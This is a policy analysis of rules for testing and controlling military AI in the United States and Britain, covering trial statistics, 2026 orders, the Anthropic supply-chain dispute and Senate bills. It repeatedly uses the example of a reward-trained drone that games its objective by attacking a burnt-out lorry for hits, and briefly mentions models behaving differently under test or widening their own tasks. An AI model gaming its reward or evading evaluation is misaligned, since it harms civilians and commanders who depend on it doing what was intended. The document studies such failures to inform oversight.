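The manual leaves the number of trials to each programme, but a programme can calculate how many it needs to support a claimed failure rate. If a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of its attacks, its chance of having no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, the programme can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

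Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

This means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is good enough. Even a good weapon can fail during the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 470 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

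All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are video frames from ten drone flights, and the frames within each flight look almost the same, they provide little more evidence than ten trials would. Ten clean trials only show that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

The system also has to stay the same, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again when engineers retrain the model. The manual notes that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so even an attempt to rebuild the tested system might not reproduce it. The Department of Defense instruction encourages Bayesian methods, which combine earlier results with new ones and can greatly reduce the number of new trials. But someone has to justify the assumption that the old model's results are informative about the new one, and this is hardest after a large update.

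Finally, the trials have to resemble actual use. A recogniser that never works in snow could have a perfect record after 300 trials on clear days. If a tenth of its wartime missions took place in snow, it would fail at least that often. An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon does badly. Trials would also be a poor guide to performance in use if the model behaved differently under test.

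The calculation also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If they counted every hit as a success, the drone that learned to attack the same burnt-out lorry could pass all 300 trials.

Few programmes can afford to fire 3,000 missiles, so testers rely heavily on simulation. The instruction requires them to validate a simulation and formally accept it for its intended use before its results count, unless the director waives the acceptance. Testers can measure the simulated weapon's failure rate very precisely with a million simulated flights, but how much they learn about the real weapon depends on how good the simulation is, and they need real trials to check that.

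### Reward-trained and generative models

The AI manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", which it leaves for an update once test procedures mature. This exclusion is a much larger gap than any of the manual's optional clauses. The drone with the burnt-out lorry was trained by reward, which is reinforcement learning, so it would fall outside the department's detailed rules for operational testing of AI. The general instruction would still apply to it, and so would Directive 3000.09 if it were an autonomous weapon.

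The exclusion of generative AI is also not fully consistent, because test plans must account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. Waiting to include generative AI may have been sensible in 2024, since bad test procedures can create false confidence. But two years later, the exclusion covers the kind of model behind much of the recent progress in AI.

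The Pentagon has also published guidebooks on developmental testing, which offer methods but don't create duties. They include the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, February 2025) and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, September 2025). The September guidebook's chapter on Pentagon policies includes Directive 3000.09 and an older test instruction, but not the 2024 instruction or the AI manual.

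In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, Congress requires a team of Pentagon officials to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, and guidelines for models it might buy. The requirement applies to AI models in general, so the framework should cover the generative ones that the manual leaves out. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the framework must include performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security, and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no passing scores, but the depth of each assessment is to depend on the risk of the model's final use.

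The deadlines are slow by the standards of AI:

- 1 June 2026: establish the team
- 1 January 2027: name leads for specialized areas
- 1 June 2027: finish the framework
- 1 January 2028: finish assessing the major AI systems in use

Only the first deadline has passed, and there is no public record that the department met it. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, but it doesn't have to tell the public. The act puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team, but the Pentagon now has a Super Intelligence Office to get AI tools to troops, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). It is unclear whether that office has taken over the AI officer's duties, including leading the team.

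A "major" system has at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues rightly object that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A model that helps twenty officers choose targets could do far more damage than one that helps 5,000 clerks write emails, but only the clerks' model would certainly need an assessment by 2028. They also point out that the act doesn't define "governance structures" or "use case-based risk", which makes it hard for Congress to judge whether the team has done its job.

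### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff. His memo reduced the authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, left one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) start lower, adding up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare unit went from 19 posts to four, and had five by January.

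The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, and not only because of staff cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes had ended or merged, and that the office decided others no longer needed its oversight. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts. According to Defense News, the office's own staff warned that the services could use the rapid routes to avoid legally required tests.

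The Pentagon argues that the office was doing unnecessary work and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. It told Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that the cuts followed a "comprehensive internal review", but lawmakers complained in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that it had provided no study to support them. The test office's acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had "continued its mission to ensure adequate testing".

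The argument about redundancy has some merit, because the services have their own test agencies and a second check takes time. Hegseth's January 2026 order to treat testing delays as risks is consistent with that argument. The argument about money is much weaker, because $300 million is about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $1.07 trillion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for defence.

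GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests and raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A service may well discover that its recogniser fails in snow, but it has an interest in the programme's survival and can more easily leave the problem out of its report when fewer outsiders read the data. The office also lost expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for autonomous weapons because jamming is a major reason to build them.

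An October 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for putting Golden Dome, the missile defence programme, on the oversight list. The letter also objects that the Pentagon told Warren on 5 August 2025 that the list had 251 programmes, then removed 94 of them two days later in a version dated 31 July.

Congress has mostly responded by asking questions. A Senate committee report called for the GAO review, and GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted senators to go further. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* urged them not to confirm the nominee for director unless she promised to oversee programmes when the relevant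 committees asked.

In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, protested again, because the test office had taken its annual reports off its public web pages. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. But POGO found that on 17 August the reports were still on the same website and only the links to them were gone. Removing the links would probably keep most voters from finding the reports, but it seems unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

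## The 2026 US orders, contract terms and draft law

The Pentagon's weapons directive and AI test manual predate the second Trump administration, which has issued its own orders on military AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a six-page strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It sets up seven projects, each with a single accountable leader. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

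Many of the orders name an official or office and a deadline, which is unusual in a strategy.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office | Justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering | Within 7 days |
| Each military department, combatant command, defence agency and field activity | Name at least three projects to follow the first seven | 8 February |
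| Chief Digital and AI Office | Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 9 April |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | 8 July |
| Leaders of the seven projects | Have intended users give a first demonstration | 9 July |

The AI office also ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. The strategy sets no deadline for testing a model, no minimum reliability score and no penalty for deploying a model that proves unreliable.

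The 2026 strategy sets more precise requirements for speed than the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020 set for caution, since the principles included no dates or responsible officials. But the department also has precise rules on caution, because the 2023 directive names the reviewers and lists what they must verify. How easily officials can now set those rules aside matters more than the difference in precision between the strategy and the principles.

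Usage is also a questionable measure of success, because staff can use a mediocre model constantly, especially if their funding depends on it. Hits were a bad measure for much the same reason in the case of the drone that kept attacking a burnt-out lorry.

### Testing and the power to waive it

Hegseth ordered the department to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. This could mean that officials should remove whatever delays testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles. Officials could therefore cite the order to justify either skipping a trial or requesting a second test range.

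The strategy also tells the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, this covers the AI test manual and the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, since neither is a statute. It is unclear whether the board now shares the deputy secretary's power to waive those reviews. Waiving the directive would presumably still trigger the notice to Congress that the fiscal 2026 act requires, but waiving the manual would not. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes.

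The AI office must also arrange for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time for a model that drafts emails, but it would leave very little time to test one that helps choose targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day for all 30 days, which would leave no time for security checks or fixes. The AI test manual excludes generative AI, so its detailed procedures wouldn't apply to most of these models.

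Hegseth told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment". He may have meant agreement between offices, a common use of the word in government, or whether an AI system pursues what its users intend. On the second reading, he had already ranked alignment failure as a smaller risk than delay for every system in the department, from a scheduling assistant to a drone swarm. The surrounding paragraph is about learning speed and rates of adoption, and it doesn't settle which meaning he intended.

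### Responsible AI and "any lawful use"

The strategy discusses "responsible AI" under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". This account of responsibility leaves out human judgment and whether a weapon attacks what its commander intended, although truthfulness does matter to an officer who asks a model about a target.

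In this memorandum, Hegseth did not repeal the five principles. He told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so it is unclear how much of the older guidance will remain in force. The 2023 directive still requires AI in weapons to follow the principles.

An "any lawful use" clause bars a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. The main argument for it is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights, rather than companies through their terms of service. It's also hard to plan an operation around software whose terms forbid certain missions.

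The clause's weakness is that many safeguards on autonomous weapons aren't laws. No US statute bans these weapons in general, and the senior reviews exist only because of a directive that the department can change or waive. If the department waived the reviews for a particular weapon, using it could still be lawful, and a supplier that had accepted the clause would have no contractual ground to object. Under the clause, the content of the law therefore matters much more than it did when suppliers could add their own limits.

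### The president's definition of a steerable system

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, takes precedence over any order Hegseth can issue. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military, including the CIA, which the weapons directive does not cover. It also replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and the accompanying guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses of AI.

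One of its four "pillars" is assurance. Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
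- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it is given.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

The definition of robustness is more demanding than the AI test manual, which, read literally, limits test cases to a system's performance envelope. Steerability is the closest of the four to alignment, since it concerns what a system pursues as well as how well it performs. But the definition does not specify who sets the objectives. The drone that kept attacking the wrecked lorry was steerable if the objective was the one its engineers rewarded, because training had made it very effective at collecting hits, but the engineers had failed to steer it if the objective was the commander's.

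The duty to ensure steerability falls on "the national security enterprise", which covers all the agencies involved. The memorandum names no official who must certify that a system is steerable before it is used. The phrase "designed to be" weakens the duty further, because a developer could show that steerability was a design goal without showing that the finished system is steerable.

The memorandum contains no test for steerability either. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods, which are to be published "where appropriate". The methods are to include ways to check conformity and sustain high-security systems, but the order doesn't mention steerability.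 Elsewhere the president tells agencies to prioritize research on making AI steerable, which suggests he doesn't regard the problem as solved.

A tester could start by changing the drone's objective, for instance from tanks to radar trucks, and counting how often it follows the new objective in places that were not in its training data. A useful trial would include chances to choose the wrong target, such as an easy tank next to a well-hidden radar truck. A perfect score would show only what the drone did in those trials. The definition refers to "internal behavior", and to check that, testers might need to examine how the model reaches its choices, which is much harder than scoring the trials.

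Controllability is easier to test, because an operator can try to stop the drone and see whether it stops. But grounding the remaining drones after a bad attack might be enough to satisfy it, as with the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable".

The order to update the weapons directive within 90 days, a deadline the Pentagon missed, also sets few requirements for its content. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's four pillars. The order itself doesn't mention human judgment. The yearly review is much more frequent than the usual ten-year cycle, but officials could complete a review without changing the text or publishing anything.

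### Keeping suppliers away from the off switch

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

There are good reasons for this. A unit under fire can't wait for a supplier's lawyers, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could use the same switch. Testing is another reason, because after an unannounced update, soldiers would be using a different model from the one testers examined.

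A developer that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would need the government's approval before making a material change to fix it. The rule concerns what a company is able to do, whatever its intentions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off, so a strict reading would require the government to have its own copy, or at least servers that the company can't control. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its developer trained before delivery to refuse certain tasks.

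The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Because assurance is one of the policies, the requirement to end contracts could in principle apply to a company that kept supplying unreliable AI. But the memorandum states no consequence for an agency that fields a system without showing that it is steerable, and outsiders can't use the memorandum to sue the agency.

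### Anthropic and the limits of a supplier's refusal

The dispute over the AI company Anthropic has tested whether a supplier's usage limits can work as a safeguard. Anthropic refused contract terms that would let the department use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers over dangers such as sabotage or spying. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

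The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. For weapons, that is partly a judgment about reliability, and a developer may know more than a buyer about its model's failures. But the developer doesn't know everything about the mission or the alternatives, and it isn't accountable to voters for either.

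Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against such limits on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling a mission-critical product and then reserving control over its lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure the product will be available to them.

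Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts under different statutes, with opposite results. On 27 August a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI use.

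On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from doing national-security work that the department considered necessary and allowed under its contract. According to Huamani, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

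On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

At the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges suggested that this helped justify the department's view of the company as a risk. But unpredictability would also be a reason not to put any large AI model in a weapon, including one from a supplier that accepts every lawful use. The argument specific to Anthropic is that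 a supplier that disagrees with its customer might act on the disagreement. The courts are still deciding how much evidence of that the government needs.

Whoever wins, a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because it covers only that supplier's product and the department can look for another model to do the same job. A refusal over safety can still be a useful warning, since the developer has a financial reason to accept a large contract. But it doesn't require anyone to test the replacement.

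### What the Senate bills would require

A statute could set limits that apply whichever company supplies the model. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved such rules for the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill. Democratic senators have also introduced three separate bills that show what the rules could look like. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly of Arizona the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff of California the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

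| | Coons and Reed | Kelly | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander has the final say |
| Main reviewer | Under secretary for research and engineering | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Before development, the same three officials as in the 2023 directive |
| Stopping a weapon | Operators can deactivate a system that shows unintended or illegal behaviour | Operators can intervene or terminate "when appropriate given system design" | Operators can terminate and disable all functions |
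| Records | System data after initial operational testing | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions |

The Coons-Reed bill would write much of the 2023 directive into law and attempt to define its vaguest phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", by setting two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if it poses little or no risk to life should it "fail to act as designed", and at Level 2 if that risk is moderate or high. Both levels describe risk, and the bill doesn't specify what a person must decide at either. For weapons, the review is also the same at both levels. "As designed" is a poor test for a learned system because, as the burnt-out lorry shows, a weapon can follow its training exactly and still do something its commander never wanted.

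Its rules on verification are stronger. The under secretary would have to verify six points before a system enters prototyping or formal development, whereas the directive exempts early prototypes from senior review. Before fielding, the under secretary would have to verify four more, including a way to monitor changes in the system's environment, data and use. Each verification would expire after three years. However, a "substantially similar variant" would count as verified without its own review, and a developer could argue that a retrained model is such a variant.

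The under secretary is an awkward choice to verify that AI weapons are ready, because the same official runs the Barrier Removal Board's side of the January strategy. That board can waive requirements to speed up AI. If the bill passed, though, its requirements would be statutory, and the board could no longer waive them.

The bill also covers AI capabilities that support weapons, which should include software that recommends targets. But it exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", and a supplier could argue that this exemption covers the same software. Congress would need to resolve this ambiguity if it wants to regulate decision support.

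The draft law would require the director of the Pentagon's test office to ensure that covered systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, whichever purchasing route the department used. This would close the gap for "middle tier" programmes. Testing would have to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", a requirement that suits learned systems well. However, the test office, which would oversee this work, has lost much of its staff.

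Kelly's bill would give the test director a stronger power, to keep a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision out of service until the director certifies it. The bill has no waiver for this requirement. The review would have to include a team that plays the enemy and tries to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon. A significant software update would require new tests. Within 18 months, the director would also have to publish benchmarks for reliability and other qualities, which could finally let outsiders compare a weapon with a published standard.

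### Intervention, records and exceptions

Two qualifications weaken Kelly's rules on human control. Designers must let operators supervise a weapon, intervene and terminate its use of force, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A designer who leaves out the radio link could argue that intervention isn't appropriate for that design. The same qualifications apply to fail-safes that enable manual control of a jammed weapon. Manual control would work on a crewed vehicle, but a remote operator may be unable to reach a jammed drone.

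Schiff's bill has a stricter rule for uncrewed platforms. A drone that loses communications would not be allowed to autonomously select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. This would also stop it from finding new targets while the enemy jams its link, and that ability is much of the military case for autonomy. Whether the restriction is a flaw depends on how much one trusts the drone to select targets correctly, compared with the military disadvantage of bringing it home.

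Schiff's bill would also require limits on a system's targets, area, time and actions that the system "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". Few other provisions in these texts deal directly with a system widening its own task. However, the bill may not make the right person accountable. The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and that officer may be too far from the attack to exercise the "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" that the bill requires.

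The records that both Kelly and Schiff require would help investigators after a bad strike. A log could record the image the vehicle recogniser received, the label it gave and what the operator did next. The "decision logic" is harder to record, because nobody wrote it and a military lawyer would learn very little from a list of the model's internal numbers.

Kelly's incident repository may do more to help the department learn from mistakes. The department would have to report malfunctions, near misses and cases where a system selected targets "inconsistent with commander intent", even if no attack followed. If an operator stopped a recogniser from attacking an ambulance, for example, there would be a useful record of the error. The repository would follow the model of aviation safety reporting, and operators could raise concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. Its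 findings would go to Congress in classified briefings at least twice a year, so the public might learn little from them.

The Coons-Reed bill has the most complicated exceptions. It keeps the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also lets the under secretary "temporarily waive" an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. This wording sets no maximum length for the waiver, although the senators may have intended a limit of one year.

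Another exception covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary must find, after a review, that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then give the defence committees 30 days to object. The comparison is sensible because human supervision doesn't always make a weapon safer. Courts may strike down the committees' veto, because in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes, which let Congress block executive action without passing a law.

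Coons and Reed would also ban the use of AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise. This would write into law a promise that is currently a matter of policy. The ban covers only the decision, so AI could still warn of an attack or recommend a launch, and a president with a few minutes to respond might depend heavily on that advice. Two other prohibitions are close to the limits Anthropic wanted. One restricts domestic surveillance without a warrant. The other bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, which is weaker than refusing to supply AI for such weapons at all.

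### Where the law stands in December 2026

None of these proposals should be read as current law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the authorization bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), the day before the president signed his memorandum. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A November budget summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*, still cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The House and Senate must agree on one text before it can go to the president, and in doing so they can easily drop rules that only one chamber supports.

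In section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act, Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on AI systems more capable than those that existed when the act passed. These include artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee does not approve individual weapons, and its report is due by 31 January 2027.

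The Pentagon may act without new legislation. The 30 November memo on the planned command for autonomous warfare calls for talks with Congress about the command's purchasing and other powers by the end of December. It states that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Vincent reports.

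## Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) covers nearly all of its AI in one directive, Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whereas the United States has separate documents for autonomous weapons, AI testing and AI contracts. The directive turns a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, into instructions for staff.

The Ministry of Defence describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially if they learn those tasks from data. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, tools that help commanders choose a course of action, and language models used in human resources. The directive doesn't cover search engines, predictive text or office tools with low-risk output. Britain's rules therefore cover reinforcement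 learning and generative AI, which the Pentagon's AI test manual excludes.

### Whom it binds

All MOD staff must apply the directive, from researchers with an early idea to soldiers who use the finished system. Their duties begin as soon as anyone identifies a possible use for AI. The ministry calls compliance a "shared endeavour" with suppliers, but the directive is addressed to its own staff, so a supplier has to meet only the requirements in its contract.

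For AI already in service, teams "should" meet the requirements as far as possible. Where they can't, they must use "tailoring", the directive's nearest equivalent to a waiver. The Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI applications cannot meet every requirement, and tailoring lets a team depart from one if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. Tailoring has no named approver and requires no notice to Parliament, whereas a Pentagon waiver of the senior weapons reviews needs the deputy secretary's approval and a notice to Congress. The extra risk should count towards the project's ethical risk rating, so a large departure could send the project to a more senior official, but only if the team rates the risk honestly.

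The directive is also inconsistent about what is compulsory. Teams "must" clearly define performance targets for AI components under the ethics chapter, but only "should" state performance requirements clearly under the requirements chapter. A team short of time could cite the weaker wording to treat this work as optional.

### Five principles and their duties

The directive copies five ethical principles word for word from the 2022 policy and attaches duties to each. The vehicle recogniser, which labels vehicles in drone pictures as tanks, lorries or ambulances, illustrates what these duties could mean in practice.

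| Principle | A duty it creates | For the vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Human centricity | Identify everyone the system affects and assess the effects on each group | Consider operators, nearby civilians and the crews of the tanks |
| Responsibility | State where people are involved and who is accountable, for each agreed use | Name who answers for the training pictures and who answers for each mission |
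| Understanding | Work out how much each group needs to understand | Make sure operators know that snow confuses the model |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias | Check for types of ambulance that the training pictures lack |
| Reliability | Set performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them | Set a maximum rate for mistaking ambulances for tanks |

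Human centricity is the broadest of the five principles. It requires a team to consider people's interests, including those of "targets of military action". The directive also tells the team to consider "seven factors" of human security, although it lists eight, such as access to food and links to cultural heritage. The ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones, so the principle doesn't prevent an attack on a tank. But the team should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider harm.

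Under the requirement for understanding, the Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a model reached an individual decision, and it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Test results may be enough for an official deciding whether to buy the recogniser, but they are less helpful to a commander looking at one vehicle, because an error rate of 2 per cent doesn't show whether the system is wrong to label that vehicle a tank.

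The principles can also conflict with each other and with military needs. The directive expects teams to balance them in almost every project, so other considerations may outweigh a principle. It allows trade-offs with operational effectiveness if a senior officer ensures that someone identifies and manages the risks.

### What the directive requires on human control

The directive's clearest statement on human control is in a footnote, which says that "there must always be context-appropriate human involvement throughout the AI-lifecycle". This involvement must achieve "meaningful human control over the operation and effects" of an autonomous system.

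"Context-appropriate" means the kind and amount of human involvement depend on the system and its use. Under the 2022 policy, it can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation in advance. A missile that nobody can recall could therefore comply if people had restricted its area, duration and targets tightly enough. The case for this flexibility is that a person with two seconds to approve a target on a blurred screen may have less real control than one who set careful limits the day before.

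The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public report on how the ministry is applying the directive, ties human intervention to accountability, saying that people who develop, assure or use a system need to intervene as far as their own legal obligations require. On this reading, a person might have nothing to do at the moment of attack if others had already met all their legal obligations.

For every mode and level of autonomy, teams must analyse which tasks go to people and which to the machine. One purpose is to prevent an "accountability gap", so that humans remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system". Accountability is easier to arrange than control, because the ministry can make a general accountable for a swarm of drones that the general cannot stop. The directive requires both, but it doesn't define "meaningful" control, so it is hard to tell how much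 control is enough.

The Ministry of Defence also refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that most concepts could become acceptable with the right design and limits. This is sensible for the recogniser, which might be safe over an empty desert but dangerous over a city. But it also means that the directive does not identify any type of weapon as prohibited.

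### From appointment to approval

Suppose the British Army wants a surveillance drone that uses the recogniser to help commanders find targets. Each of the ministry's main organisations, including the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the project team must identify theirs. The person responsible for the project must also inform that officer if the AI is "medium or high risk". However, the directive's risk levels are minor, moderate, major, severe and critical, with none called medium or high.

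These senior officers make sure that their organisation has people and procedures to develop, test and certify AI systems, and a route for serious risks to reach someone senior. MOD explains that the officers don't develop, test or certify the systems themselves. The directive recommends, but doesn't require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects. The ethics manager may also have another job, such as safety manager.

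At the start, the team must seek legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment, which it must repeat if material changes alter the risk. The risk rating combines impact and likelihood and determines who must approve the project. The Army can approve projects with minor or moderate risk itself. Those with major risk go to a body such as the ministry's investment approvals committee, and those with critical risk go to the second permanent under secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. A cheap project can therefore reach ministers on ethical grounds even if it falls below the usual thresholds for financial risk.

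The approval level should depend on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if controls are in place "and working as intended". Suppose the drone's recogniser labels one ambulance in twenty as a tank, and the control is an operator who checks every label. If the operator catches nearly every mistake, the residual risk is low and approval stays within the Army. But an operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may stop looking closely at the next one. The team has to make its first rating at the start, before trials with real operators can show whether the control works.

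Under the directive, AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, and AI in novel and contentious applications "merit special attention". It is unclear whether all such projects must go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. The directive requires referral for them and for other projects "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", and that condition might apply only to the other projects. If it applies to weapons too, the Army could rate a missile with the recogniser as a moderate risk and not refer it.

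The ministry must halt development or use if the ethical risks are unacceptable. For example, if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must stop using it until it has been reviewed "at the appropriate level". The directive doesn't specify who must order the halt, and the first person to notice the problem may be an operator during a battle.

Every year, each organisation's executive board must send the second permanent under secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The statements give the ministry's leadership a way to find out whether projects followed the process. The directive sets no penalty for a board whose statement is late or unconvincing.

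### The operating envelope and the safety evidence

The team must define the recogniser's operating envelope and explain it to operators and to whoever owns the risk. It must also have measures to limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function.

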